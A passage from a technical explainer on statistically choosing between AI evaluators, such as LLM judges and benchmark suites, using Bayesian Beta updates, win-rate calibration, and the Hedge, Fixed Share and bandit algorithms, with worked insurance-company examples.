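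The company doesn't have to wait until the difference is statistically clear. It must follow one evaluator or the other, and waiting would mean staying with A, which is probably worse. The stricter rule in *Don't Pass@k* (2025), to declare one model better than another only when the intervals around their estimated scores don't overlap, is sensible for a published claim.

Collecting more verified outcomes is worthwhile only if they could change the choice. One more case could not change it, because B would still lead by 0.76 to 0.74 even if A got it right and B got it wrong. Two more cases could reverse the order only if A got both right and B got both wrong, and the chance of that is less than 3%.

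The company can also estimate the most that further checking could be worth. If it knew both accuracies exactly, it would sometimes switch to A, which would save an average of about $2,200 per future comparison. Twenty more verified comparisons would save about $900 per future comparison, but checking 500 claims for each of the twenty would take more than 3,300 hours of staff time in total. The company should therefore stop here unless it expects to compare models very often. If B had started from Beta(5,5), which would have tied the two evaluators, the maximum would be about $4,500.

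Software for AI testing often stops at a chosen level of precision instead. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute that ends a test once the interval around a model's estimated score is narrow enough. In nine trial settings of about 2,000 planned runs each, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs while changing the score by an average of 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. This is a good rule for reporting a score, but when choosing between evaluators it can require more checks long after the winner is obvious.

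### Correcting a judge's win rates

So far each evaluator has had a single accuracy, but an evaluator may recognise one model's good answers more reliably than the other's. *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) made an early attempt to correct for this with Beta distributions.

Let p be the share of letter pairs in which experts would prefer X's letter, and k the share in which the judge prefers it. Let q₀ be the judge's accuracy when X's letter really is better and q₁ its accuracy when Y's is. The judge picks X either correctly or by mistake, so:

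k = p × q₀ + (1−p) × (1−q₁)

Solving for the true win rate gives:

p = (k + q₁ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose B prefers X's letter in 60% of pairs, with q₀ = 0.9 and q₁ = 0.6. Then p = 0.2/0.5 = 40%, so the experts would prefer Y. Nobody knows B's preference rate, q₀ or q₁ exactly, so Gao and colleagues give each a Beta distribution based on the available counts, draw 10,000 sets of values and calculate p for each set. The spread of these p values shows how uncertain the corrected win rate is.

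They also tried a second method, which estimates the judges' accuracies and the right answers together from the pattern of votes. Without human labels, they gave each accuracy a Beta(2,1) prior, on the assumption that judges usually beat guessing. When the labels came from a different pair of models, they scaled them down to count as only two imagined cases, because the judge's accuracy might not carry over to the new pair.

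The second method, using labels borrowed from another pair of models, cut the average error in the win rate from 16.7 to 11.0 points on a set of summaries and from 6.5 to 3.3 on a set of stories, but the error rose slightly on another set of stories, from 7.9 to 8.1. The simpler method clearly helped only on the summaries. Both methods were generally more accurate than the uncorrected win rate when people had labelled about 30% of the pairs under study. The judges on these three datasets were GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, so the error rates are out of date, but the formula applies to any judge.

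Later work has focused on the formula's weaknesses. When q₀ + q₁ is close to 1, the judge is hardly better than guessing, and the formula divides by a number near zero, which magnifies every error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that a non-Bayesian version of the correction gave intervals too wide to be useful, and that newer methods for biased judges with few labels did better.

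Accuracies borrowed from one model can also be misleading for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested a judge on two models' answers to biology questions. q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In such a case, applying one model's calibration to both can rank the worse model first with high confidence.

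The same reasoning works for pass-or-fail decisions. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) moves the pass mark to allow for the judge's errors. If the company will accept up to 10% bad letters, and its judge flags 80% of bad letters and 5% of good ones, a model exactly at the limit would have 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5% = 12.5% of its letters flagged. The company should compare the share of letters the judge flags with 12.5%. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses the second of the 2024 methods to rank individual verdicts by how likely they are to be wrong, which could help a company decide which ones to check.

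### What the update takes for granted

Adding up successes and failures makes sense only if the cases are exchangeable, so that each one is equally informative about future cases. But real test results often come in clumps. Buran and Čadek note in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations often vary more than independent successes and failures would, especially for AI agents. Their statistical model fit two benchmarks much better when it allowed for the extra variation.

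Correlated errors could reverse the company's choice. Suppose the 20 comparisons involve models from only five developers, and an evaluator that misjudges one of a developer's models tends to misjudge the others. The 20 comparisons might then provide only as much information as 8 independent ones. With the same success rates, A would have a mean of 0.76 and B 0.73, because the priors count for more when there is less evidence.

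The update also assumes stationarity. If the model behind B has changed since the first comparisons, part of B's record describes a different judge.

Finally, it assumes that the verified outcomes are correct. If claims staff pick the wrong model in 10% of comparisons, independently of B's mistakes, an evaluator with a true accuracy of 0.9 will appear to be right only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. If staff and B make the same mistakes, for instance because both favor long letters, B will look more accurate than it is. This risk is greater when other judges replace experts. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) updates a Beta prior for each scoring rubric by counting how often several AI judges agree, with no human labels, so it measures consistency rather than accuracy.

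### The dispute over priors

A company can test a family prior by predicting each member's record from the records of the others. It can't do this for B, which has no family, and when an evaluator's record is short, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. For an evaluator that has been right in three of four cases, a Beta(2,2) prior gives a posterior mean of 0.63 and a Beta(8,2) prior gives 0.79. Four cases are too few to show which prior was better.

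Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, chose mainly non-Bayesian methods for a software package that analyses AI tests. Arawjo sees the appeal of Bayesian methods for small samples but notes that users can find priors hard to construct. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. Mudd and colleagues, who use Bayesian methods, warn that results may be especially sensitive to the prior when someone has selected the best of many candidates.

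Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, answer the general objection to priors by pointing out that conventional methods also make assumptions, in effect using an unstated uniform prior. An explicit prior lets others see the assumption and try a different one. This is a good argument for publishing the prior, but it doesn't show that any particular prior is right. A researcher with only four cases can reasonably decline to report a result and wait for more data. The company has to adopt X or Y, and even if it sets the prior aside, it is still deciding how much to trust a short record.

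The company can check whether the disagreement matters by repeating the calculation with every prior that its staff seriously defend. B ranks above A under any prior centred on 0.5 that is weaker than Beta(5,5), which carries the same weight as ten verified cases. Staff who disagree about B therefore only need to decide whether their doubts about it should carry more weight than that.

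## Weighting a fixed set of evaluators by their record

The Bayesian update needs a prior and assumes that past cases are representative of future ones. *Prediction with expert advice*, a branch of learning theory, needs no model of how evaluators make mistakes. It provides a rule for shifting weight between evaluators as verified outcomes come in, and a bound on how much worse the rule can do than the best evaluator in the pool, even if the mistakes come in the worst possible order.

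Suppose the insurance company expects to choose between two models 50 times. Each time, A, B and C each pick a model, the company adopts one of the two, and claims staff later establish which was better. An evaluator's *loss* is 1 if it picked the worse model and 0 if it picked the better one. The loss can also be a fraction, for example when the model it picked was only slightly worse. Regret is again the company's total loss minus the best evaluator's.

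### The Hedge algorithm

The standard rule is Hedge, which the computer scientists Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire devised. Neuteboom (2020), in *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment*, gives a clear account of it. Each evaluator starts with a weight, here 1/3. For each decision, the company then does the following:

1. It draws one evaluator at random, using the weights as probabilities, and adopts the model which that evaluator picked.
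2. When the verified outcome arrives, it multiplies every evaluator's weight by exp(−η × loss).
3. It divides the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.

The *learning rate* η sets how much a mistake lowers an evaluator's weight. For N evaluators and T decisions, the usual choice is η = √(8 ln N / T), which is about 0.42 for three evaluators and 50 decisions. At that rate, a wrong pick cuts an evaluator's weight by about a third in step 2.

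Suppose that in the first decision A and B pick X, C picks Y, and staff later find that Y was better. The weights of A and B fall to 0.28 each and C's rises to 0.43. After many decisions, only the totals matter:

| Evaluator | Wrong picks out of 50 | exp(−0.42 × wrong picks) | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | 0.0151 | 0.88 |
| A | 15 | 0.0019 | 0.11 |
| C | 20 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

An older rule, *weighted majority*, updates the weights in much the same way but always adopts the model with more weight behind it. This is easier to explain to a manager. But if two evaluators always disagree and the outcome always goes against the one with more weight, the company will be wrong all 50 times, even though the better evaluator will be wrong at most 25 times. Drawing at random prevents this. Real outcomes rarely follow such a pattern, so a company that dislikes choosing software at random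 could reasonably use weighted majority and give up the stronger guarantee.

### Why Hedge has limited regret

The proof tracks the sum of the weights, a method that the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) also uses. Let W be the sum the weights would have if the company skipped step 3. W starts at 1, and each decision multiplies it by the weighted average of exp(−η × loss). By a standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, this average is at most exp(−η × ℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the company's expected loss on that decision. After T decisions, therefore:

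W ≤ exp(−η × L_company + η²T/8)

W is also at least as large as the best evaluator's own share of it:

W ≥ (1/N) × exp(−η × L_best)

Putting the two together and taking logarithms gives:

L_company − L_best ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The term (ln N)/η accounts for not knowing at the start which evaluator is best, and ηT/8 accounts for overreacting to single outcomes. Raising the learning rate η reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes them equal, and their sum is then √(T ln N / 2). For the company, each term is about 2.6 and the bound is about 5.2.

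B was wrong 10 times, so the company should expect to be wrong at most 15.2 times. If the mistakes were scattered at random over the 50 decisions, the figure would be closer to 13. A company that picked one of the three evaluators at random and used it throughout would be wrong 15 times on average. Hedge will probably do better than that over 50 decisions, but its guarantee doesn't ensure it, because 15.2 is slightly more than 15.

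The formula also assumes that the company knows T in advance. If it doesn't, it can use a learning rate that falls over time. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves that the rate √(4 ln N / t) at decision t keeps regret below √(T ln N) no matter when the company stops. After 50 decisions, this bound is 7.4, compared with 5.2 when T is known.

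### Large pools and lucky evaluators

The bound grows very slowly with the size of the pool, rising only from 5.2 to about 13 with 1,000 evaluators instead of three. Pool size matters even less if many of the 1,000 are good, because the same proof works for a group of evaluators, with the group's combined weight in place of 1/N. If 100 of the 1,000 do equally well, the bound relative to them is about 7.6, provided the company sets η accordingly. Neuteboom describes a later algorithm, Squint, that gets this kind of benefit without requiring the company to know the right learning rate.

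Much of the remaining regret comes from luck. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) considers a pool in which every evaluator is a fair coin. No rule can average fewer than 25 wrong choices out of 50, but the luckiest of three coins will be wrong only about 22 times, so every rule has an expected regret of about 3. With 1,000 coins, the unavoidable regret is more than 11, not far below Hedge's bound of 13. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on the √(T ln N) rate in the worst case.

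This is the optimizer's curse again, because regret compares the company with the best-performing evaluator, chosen after the fact. When evaluators have stable accuracies, Seldin considers it more reasonable to compare the company with the evaluator with the best expected performance.

Regret can be far below the bound when conditions are easier. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) tested a similar rule on five AI agents. After 100 rounds, regret was between 0.60 and 1.25 for learning rates from 0.01 to 1, while √(T ln N) is nearly 13. After 1,000 rounds with a learning rate of 0.1, the rule did slightly better than the best fixed set of weights.

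### Initial weights as a prior

The company need not start with equal weights. If it has audited A and knows little about B, it can give A more weight. In the proof, the best evaluator's initial weight w then replaces 1/N, and the regret bound becomes:

ln(1/w)/η + ηT/8

The cost of having distrusted a good evaluator is therefore ln(1/w), divided by the learning rate:

| Best evaluator's initial weight | Cost of the initial weight | Regret bound for 50 decisions |
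|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.33 | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 0.05 | 7.1 | 9.8 |
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 13.6 |

Compared with equal weights, initial trust in the right evaluator prevents about two wrong choices, while strong initial distrust of it can add more than eight. If the company starts with a weight of 0.90 on A and 0.05 on B, B must make seven fewer mistakes than A to catch up. If B made 10 mistakes and A made 15, B would still have less than half of A's weight after all 50 decisions. An evaluator that starts with no weight can never gain any, so *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023), which uses Hedge to study bidding, requires every initial weight to be positive.

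Hedge is identical to Bayesian updating when η = 1, each evaluator gives a probability that X is better, and its loss is the *log loss*. The log loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the evaluator gave to what happened, so Hedge multiplies the evaluator's weight by exp(ln p) = p, as Bayes' rule does.

If the company uses the weighted average of the evaluators' probabilities as its forecast, its regret in log loss is at most ln(1/w), where w is the best evaluator's starting weight, however many decisions it makes. This follows from a general inequality in *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning* (2022), in which the penalty for overreacting to single outcomes is zero for log loss. With three evaluators weighted equally at the start, the limit is about 1.1. The drawback is that log loss has no upper limit, so an evaluator that gives 0% to something that then happens permanently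 loses all its weight.

For right-or-wrong verdicts, Hedge with η = 0.42 updates like a Bayesian who believes the best evaluator is right 60% of the time. Someone who knew the figure was 80% would use η = 1.39 and shift weight more than three times as fast. Hedge updates more slowly to guard against a misleading early record. The Beta update avoids this problem by estimating each evaluator's accuracy from the data, but it assumes exchangeability, which Hedge does not.

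### Seeing only some of the outcomes

One verified outcome is usually enough to score every evaluator in the pool. If staff establish that Y is better, the company knows that C was right and A and B were wrong. This works only if all three evaluators have given a verdict and staff have looked at both models. A company that runs only the evaluator it intends to follow doesn't learn what the others would have picked.

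Theorists call this *bandit* feedback, after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler sees only the payout of the machine they play. The company must then *explore*, or sometimes follow an evaluator that doesn't currently look best. Suppose B is wrong on its first trial and C is right. A company that always follows the evaluator with the best success rate would never try B again, because B's rate would stay at zero and C's can never fall that low.

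Exp3, a version of Hedge for bandit feedback, corrects for the missing information by dividing the chosen evaluator's loss by the probability of choosing it and recording zero for the others (*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, 2012). Suppose the company has a 10% chance of following C, and C is wrong, a loss of 1. C's recorded loss is 10 if the company follows it and zero otherwise, so it averages the correct value of 1. But individual entries are very noisy, which raises the bound.

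The usual bound for Exp3 is √(2TN ln N), which is about 18 for the company. Added to B's 10 mistakes, that allows 28 wrong choices out of 50, worse than tossing a coin. With 1,000 evaluators the bound exceeds 800, which is meaningless for 50 decisions. Bandit feedback increases the bound by a factor of the square root of the number of options, which is enough to make the guarantee useless for a small buyer, although the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) describes the increase as "only a factor". Running all three evaluators every time is almost certainly cheaper, since one verified comparison takes nearly 170 hours of staff time.

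That staff time is also a reason to verify only some of the decisions. The company could check each decision with a probability of, say, 20%, and multiply the losses it sees by five. It can also focus its checks on decisions where A, B and C disagree, since these help it choose between them. When all three pick the same model, they have the same loss, so checking the decision doesn't change their relative weights. The company still needs to check some unanimous decisions if it wants to know how often all three are wrong together.

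### Experiments with language models as experts

Recent experiments mostly use these methods to choose a model, not an evaluator. The "experts" are language models that answer prompts, and the feedback is a reference answer or a grade. The same mathematics applies to choosing an evaluator, but there is less feedback to learn from. A developer can collect thousands of graded answers, whereas the insurance company gets one graded verdict per evaluator from each verified comparison of two models.

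Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Which LLM to pick?*, combined exponential weights with a small number of reference answers. Their method is more likely to request a reference answer when the models' answers differ and the weights don't yet clearly favour one model. They tested it on 10 datasets with more than 130 models in total. It needed up to 71.67% fewer reference answers than the strongest competing method to identify the best model reliably.

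The advantage was less consistent when the goal was to find any model within 2.5% of the best score. The method needed fewer reference answers on five datasets, made no difference on three, and needed 20% and 28% more on the other two. Turrin and colleagues drew each stream of prompts at random from a fixed dataset, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when the prompts change over time.

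If all the prompts are available at the start, the chooser can search them for the most informative ones. Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, did this for 156 models on 23 datasets. After obtaining each reference answer, they multiplied each model's probability of being the best by exp(score/τ), which is Hedge with a learning rate of 1/τ. They then picked the prompt on which the answers of the most likely candidates differed most. On every dataset, this method needed fewer reference answers than the best alternative, by up to 81.8%. They started with equal probabilities but note that a user with prior information could start with unequal ones.

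Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much bandit feedback hurts performance in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*. Their algorithms send each of 60,000 prompts to one of six models and learn which model suits which kind of prompt. They may check only a limited number of answers. In one setting, a check grades all six models' answers to a prompt. In the other, it grades only the answer of the model that received the prompt.

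| Checks allowed | Regret when a check grades all six models | Regret when it grades only the chosen model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 3,583 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 2,296 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 1,568 |

Checking all six models 1,000 times produces 6,000 grades, but this led to less than half the regret of 20,000 grades of chosen models. Carefully selecting what to check helped most in the bandit setting, where it cut regret from 2,091 to 1,568 with 20,000 checks. When every check covered all six models and the budget was 1,000 or 2,000 checks, grading the current prompt did slightly better than searching past prompts for informative ones.

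Experts can also cost different amounts to run. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) uses head-to-head comparisons to find the best model when some models are more expensive to query. It assumes that one model would beat every other in such comparisons, which the study found to be true in several real datasets. *Budgeted Online Active Learning with Expert Advice and Episodic Priors* (2025) points out that much earlier work reduced the number of checks without planning for a fixed budget or a deadline, and most companies have both.

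All of these methods depend on correct feedback. GPT-4 graded the answers in one of Wei and colleagues' two datasets, and two of the six models were versions of GPT-4. Low regret on that dataset means choosing the models whose answers GPT-4 graded highest, and human readers might prefer others. Turrin and colleagues measured quality by similarity to a reference answer, which is itself an automatic evaluation.

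Using a weak judge more often doesn't necessarily correct its errors. *Beyond Static Bias* (2026) models a cheap judge's error as one part that shrinks with repeated use and another that never goes away. The paper assumes this split rather than measuring it. But if a judge has a lasting bias, an algorithm that learns only from that judge's grades will settle on the option that judge grades highest, however many grades it collects.

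A company can run Hedge in a spreadsheet, so it has little reason to show the record to a language model and let it decide which evaluators to trust. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (Anand, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on artificial prediction tasks. Qwen-3-14B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3 kept written notes between rounds. Both had higher regret than a small transformer, trained for the purpose, that carried its memory forward as continuous numbers.

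### The limits of low regret

Hedge can't make up for a pool of poor evaluators. If the best evaluator had been wrong in 20 of the 50 decisions, the guarantee would allow 25 wrong choices, as many as you would expect from tossing a coin. The guarantee is also relative to the best single evaluator over the whole period, which is a low standard if the best evaluator changes halfway through. Other rules, such as Fixed Share, are designed for that case.

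The best single evaluator, which the usual guarantees use as their standard, may also be a low standard when several evaluators are good, as Liu and Etesami argue in *Online Mixture of Experts*. If three evaluators are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. Liu and Etesami designed algorithms that learn which evaluators to include in a vote and how much weight to give each one. On a set of common-sense questions, their method chose three of five language models and reached 81% accuracy, against 66% for another learning algorithm. That comparison doesn't show how much the vote improved on its best member.

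The company can get some of this benefit from ordinary Hedge by adding the majority vote of A, B and C as a fourth evaluator. This raises the bound only from 5.2 to 5.9. If the majority vote is better than B, the company will shift weight towards it.

The larger obstacle is the number of decisions required. With N evaluators and T decisions, Hedge's regret per decision is at most √(ln N / 2T). To guarantee an error rate within 5 percentage points of the best of three evaluators, the company would need about 220 verified comparisons between models. At 500 claims per comparison, verification would take nearly 37,000 hours of staff time.

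Comparing individual letters provides decisions much faster than comparing models. B and C can each pick one of two letters for a claim. Checking 500 claims would take as much staff time as a single comparison between models, and would bring the guarantee to within 2.6 percentage points of the better of B and C. This method can't include A, which doesn't evaluate letters, and a good record on letters doesn't guarantee a good record on models.

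With the 20 comparisons that the insurers have, the regret bound for three evaluators is 3.3 wrong choices. B made only three fewer mistakes than A in those comparisons, so the bound allows a result as bad as following A throughout. With so few comparisons, the choice between A and B still depends mostly on the prior and on how well the 20 cases represent future ones.

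## When evaluators change or the pool is incomplete

Hedge's guarantee is weak when the best evaluator changes partway through. Suppose B, the AI judge, makes few mistakes until its provider replaces the underlying model, and C, the fact checklist, makes few mistakes after that. Over the whole period both have mediocre records, so the company could do as well as the better one and still follow the wrong evaluator half the time.

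### Switching regret and Fixed Share

*Switching regret* is the company's loss minus the loss of the best sequence of evaluators in hindsight with at most m changes. In this example, the best sequence with one change uses B before the update and C after it. When m = 0, switching regret equals ordinary regret.

Hedge can have large switching regret because it drives a losing evaluator's weight close to zero. Hu (2026) points out in *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* that such an evaluator regains weight only gradually, even after it becomes the best.

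If two evaluators have losses of 0.1 and 0.4 per round, their total losses after 100 rounds are 10 and 40. With η = 0.2, Hedge then gives the second evaluator a weight of about 0.25%. If the loss rates swap at that point, the gap of 30 shrinks by only 0.3 per round, so Hedge takes about 100 more rounds to give the second evaluator the larger weight.

Fixed Share adds one step to each round of Hedge. After the usual update, it takes a fraction α of the total weight and spreads it evenly over the N evaluators. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, write this as:

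new weight = α/N + (1−α) × weight after the Hedge update

If the company's weights after 50 decisions were 0.88 for B, 0.11 for A and 0.01 for C, sharing with α = 0.05 would change them to about 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03. No evaluator's weight can fall below α/N, so any evaluator that becomes the best can gain weight quickly.

In the example with two evaluators, Fixed Share with α = 0.02 changes its top-weighted evaluator about 23 rounds after the swap. Over all 200 rounds, its total loss is about 16.5 higher than that of a chooser who switched at exactly the right moment, and Hedge's is about 30 higher.

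Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that over T rounds, against any sequence with m changes:

switching regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8 + (m/η) × ln(N/α) + ((T−1−m)/η) × ln(1/(1−α))

The terms (ln N)/η + ηT/8 are Hedge's own bound. Each change of evaluator adds ln(N/α)/η, because the new best evaluator may have to start from a weight of α/N. Each round without a change adds ln(1/(1−α))/η, because weight is moved away from an evaluator that is still the best.

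For the example, the bound is about 51, or about 28 with the best choice of α and η. With three evaluators, 50 decisions and one change, the best settings give a bound of about 13 extra wrong choices, compared with 5.2 when nothing changes. If the best sequence made 10 mistakes, the company could make about 23, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

### The cost of forgetting

Fixed Share adds unnecessary loss if the swap never happens. In the example, it keeps about 14% of the weight on the worse evaluator, which adds about 4.3 units of loss every 100 rounds for as long as the company uses Fixed Share. Hedge adds about 3.5 units in total while it finds the better evaluator, and almost none after that.

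*Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2013) identifies two drawbacks of Fixed Share. The user has to set the switching rate α in advance, and the regret keeps growing with time even if the best evaluator changes only a few times. The paper describes several remedies, including learning the rate from the data and lowering it over time.

If α is 1/t in round t, for example, the penalty for 1,000 rounds without a change is ln(1,000)/η, or 6.9/η, compared with about 20/η for a constant α of 0.02. But the penalty for a late change is larger. With two evaluators, it is about 7.6/η for a change around round 1,000, instead of 4.6/η.

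The company can also share the weight unevenly if it has an idea of which evaluator will take over. Hu shows that the penalty for a change includes ln(1/q), where q is the fraction of the shared weight that goes to the evaluator that takes over. With three evaluators and even sharing, this term is 1.1. If the company sends 80% of the shared weight to C and C takes over, the term falls to 0.2. It rises to 2.3 if an evaluator that receives 10% takes over instead.

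Hu trained a transformer to set, after each round, the learning rate, how much to share and where to share it. The transformer had the lowest average switching regret on all seven kinds of changing artificial data tested. The insurance company has far too few decisions to train such a controller, so it would have to set these values by judgement.

### Discounting and sliding windows

The company can give old losses less influence instead of sharing weight. With *discounting*, it multiplies each evaluator's total loss by a factor γ below 1 before adding the new loss. With a *sliding window*, it counts only the most recent rounds. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes the window as a 100% discount on everything older than a chosen age.

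The table applies Hedge to these adjusted losses in the same example, with η = 0.2 throughout.

| Rule | Rounds after the swap until the favourite changes | Extra loss per 100 rounds if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 100 | almost 0 |
| Fixed Share, α = 0.02 | 23 | 4.3 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.98 | 31 | 1.4 |
| Window of 50 rounds | 25 | 1.4 |

The window does well here partly because the losses are constant. Real verdicts are either right or wrong, so error rates over a few rounds are noisy. A window of 10 rounds would react to the swap after five rounds, but if the two evaluators were wrong at random 10% and 40% of the time, it would favour the worse one about 5% of the time even without a swap.

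Chernov and Zhdanov (2010), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss*, prove that regret in discounted losses can stay below √(ln N / (1−γ)). For three evaluators and γ = 0.95, which gives the company an effective memory of about 20 decisions, the bound is 4.7. The largest possible discounted loss is 20, so the company's discounted error rate could still be about 23 percentage points higher than the best evaluator's. The method also lets γ vary, so a company could keep it at 1 most of the time and lower it sharply when it knows something has changed.

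The company can apply the same idea to the Beta update by giving old cases less than full weight. Suppose 12 of B's 20 verified cases date from before the provider's update, and B was right in 11 of those and in 6 of the 8 since. With the prior Beta(2,2), B's estimated accuracy depends on how much the old cases count:

- full weight: 19/24 ≈ 0.79
- half weight: 13.5/18 = 0.75
- no weight: 8/12 ≈ 0.67

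A's estimate is 0.73, so the company should switch to A only if it thinks the update made most of B's old record irrelevant. It could look for evidence by running the old and new versions of B on the same letters, if the provider still offers both.

### Noticing a change

*Score-based Change Point Detection via Tracking the Best of Infinitely Many Experts* (Markovich and Puchkin, 2024) detects changes by running versions of Hedge and Fixed Share on the same data and subtracting Fixed Share's total loss from Hedge's. While nothing changes, Hedge does about as well as Fixed Share. After a change, Fixed Share adapts faster, so the difference grows quickly. In the example with two evaluators, Fixed Share is about 3 units behind at the swap and moves ahead about 28 rounds later. The rapid growth shows that the better evaluator has changed, but not whether the cause is a new version of the judge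 or a new kind of model under test.

A company that runs only its current favourite suite may not notice a change. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that if a rule's regret over T rounds grows only logarithmically when nothing changes, its regret must be at least of order T/log T in some cases where the options do change. Such a rule tries an apparently inferior option so rarely that the option can improve and stay unused for a long time.

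*Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments* (Wei, Hong and Lu, 2017) considers a case where accuracies change once and there is no noise. A chooser who sees every option's loss can then keep regret below a constant, however many rounds T there are, while one who sees only the chosen option's loss can't avoid a regret of about √T. Running A, B and C on every comparison is therefore even more valuable when their accuracies may change.

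Gradual changes are harder to handle than a single abrupt one. Wei, Hong and Lu prove that when accuracies drift, regret can grow with the cube root of T even if the chooser sees every loss and both total drift and total noise are limited. A provider's update to a judge usually causes an abrupt change, while a suite is more likely to drift if its questions slowly leak into training data.

### Evaluators that arrive later

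New benchmarks and judges appear often, so the pool rarely stays fixed. Suppose suite D arrives after the company has made 20 decisions. If D starts with a loss of zero, it has an unfair advantage over evaluators that have had 20 chances to make mistakes. Resetting every weight would throw away what the company has learned.

*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) uses an "abstention trick". Until D arrives, the company treats it as if it had made the same forecasts as the company. With log loss, this keeps D's share of the total weight equal to the company's prior for D. If that prior is 25%, D enters with a weight of 0.25, and A, B and C divide the other 0.75 according to their records.

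Mourtada and Maillard count regret relative to D only from its arrival. If D is the only newcomer at decision 20, one version of their method keeps the company's regret in log loss below ln(20) + ln(1 + ln 50) ≈ 4.6 after 50 decisions. The bound is 1.1 with three equally weighted evaluators from the start, so the guarantee is weaker when an evaluator arrives late. But the 4.6 doesn't depend on how many evaluators arrive after D. Mourtada and Maillard expect similar results for losses such as right-or-wrong verdicts, with learning rates that vary over time.

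This also makes a known update to B simple to handle. The company can add the new version to the pool as a separate evaluator and leave the old version's record unchanged. It can still use that record to choose the new version's starting weight.

### Pools of unknown size

The number of evaluators in a pool can be misleading. Ten judges that run on the same model with slightly different prompts may behave almost like one judge. Chernov and Vovk (2014), in *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts*, give a bound that doesn't depend on the pool's size. If at least a fraction ε of the evaluators have a total loss of L or less after T decisions, then:

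company's loss ≤ L + 2√(T ln(1/ε)) + 7√T

They call 1/ε the *effective* number of evaluators, and the company need not know it in advance.

The guarantee is too weak for small buyers. After 50 decisions, the 7√T term alone is 49.5, so the bound allows the company to be wrong almost every time. With ε = 1/10, the company would need about 40,000 verified decisions to guarantee an error rate within 5 percentage points of the good evaluators' rate.

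Adding copies of a bad suite to the pool also reduces ε. If the pool has one good suite and 99 near-copies of a bad one, ε is 1/100. The company can avoid this by grouping near-copies and giving each group an equal share of the initial weight.

### Pools without a good member

Suppose A, B and C are wrong in 24, 25 and 26 of 50 decisions. A company with zero regret would still be wrong 24 times. The weights don't show how bad the evaluators are, because they always add up to one. The company has to compare the losses with a standard from outside the pool, such as coin flips. The luckiest of three fair coins would be wrong only about 22 times, so these records give no reason to trust A, B or C.

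The company can protect itself by adding an option with a known loss. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (Koolen and de Rooij, 2008) describes this kind of safeguard against overconfident forecasters, which adds a "safe" expert that always gives every outcome the same probability. A more useful option for the company is to use no evaluator and have claims staff review both models before it chooses.

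Suppose the delay from reviewing first costs $30,000, and adopting the worse model costs $100,000. Abstaining then has a fixed loss of 0.3, so it is better than following any evaluator that is wrong more than 30% of the time. If the company adds abstaining as a fourth option in Hedge, its total loss over 50 decisions is at most 50 × 0.3 + 5.9 ≈ 21. Without this option, the bound would be 24 + 5.2 ≈ 29.

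The protection depends on scoring every option by what the company cares about. In *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (Chernov and Vovk, 2009), each expert scores the chooser and itself by its own loss function, which may differ between experts and change over time. This makes sense when each measure matters in its own right, but not when the measures are flawed proxies for the quality of the letters.

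### More questions or more suites

Even if every suite in the pool is sound, a small set of suites may give an unrepresentative picture of a model. Suppose the company averages a model's scores on B suites with n questions each. (B here is a number, not the AI judge.) The model's result on one question is the sum of three parts:

- μ, its average score across all the suites the company might have used
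- a suite effect, which is the same for every question in a suite and varies between suites with standard deviation σₛ
- a question effect, which varies within a suite with standard deviation σᵢ

Averaging n independent questions divides the variance of the question effect by n, but it leaves the suite effect untouched because every question in the suite shares it. One suite's average therefore has a variance of σₛ² + σᵢ²/n. Averaging B independent suites divides the whole expression by B:

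variance of the overall average = σₛ²/B + σᵢ²/(Bn)

Let σₛ = 0.08, so that the model's underlying score typically differs by about 8 percentage points from one suite to another. Let σᵢ = 0.5, the value for right-or-wrong questions that the model gets right half the time. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

| Suites | Questions per suite | Total questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
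| 3 | 500 | 1,500 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 0.046 |
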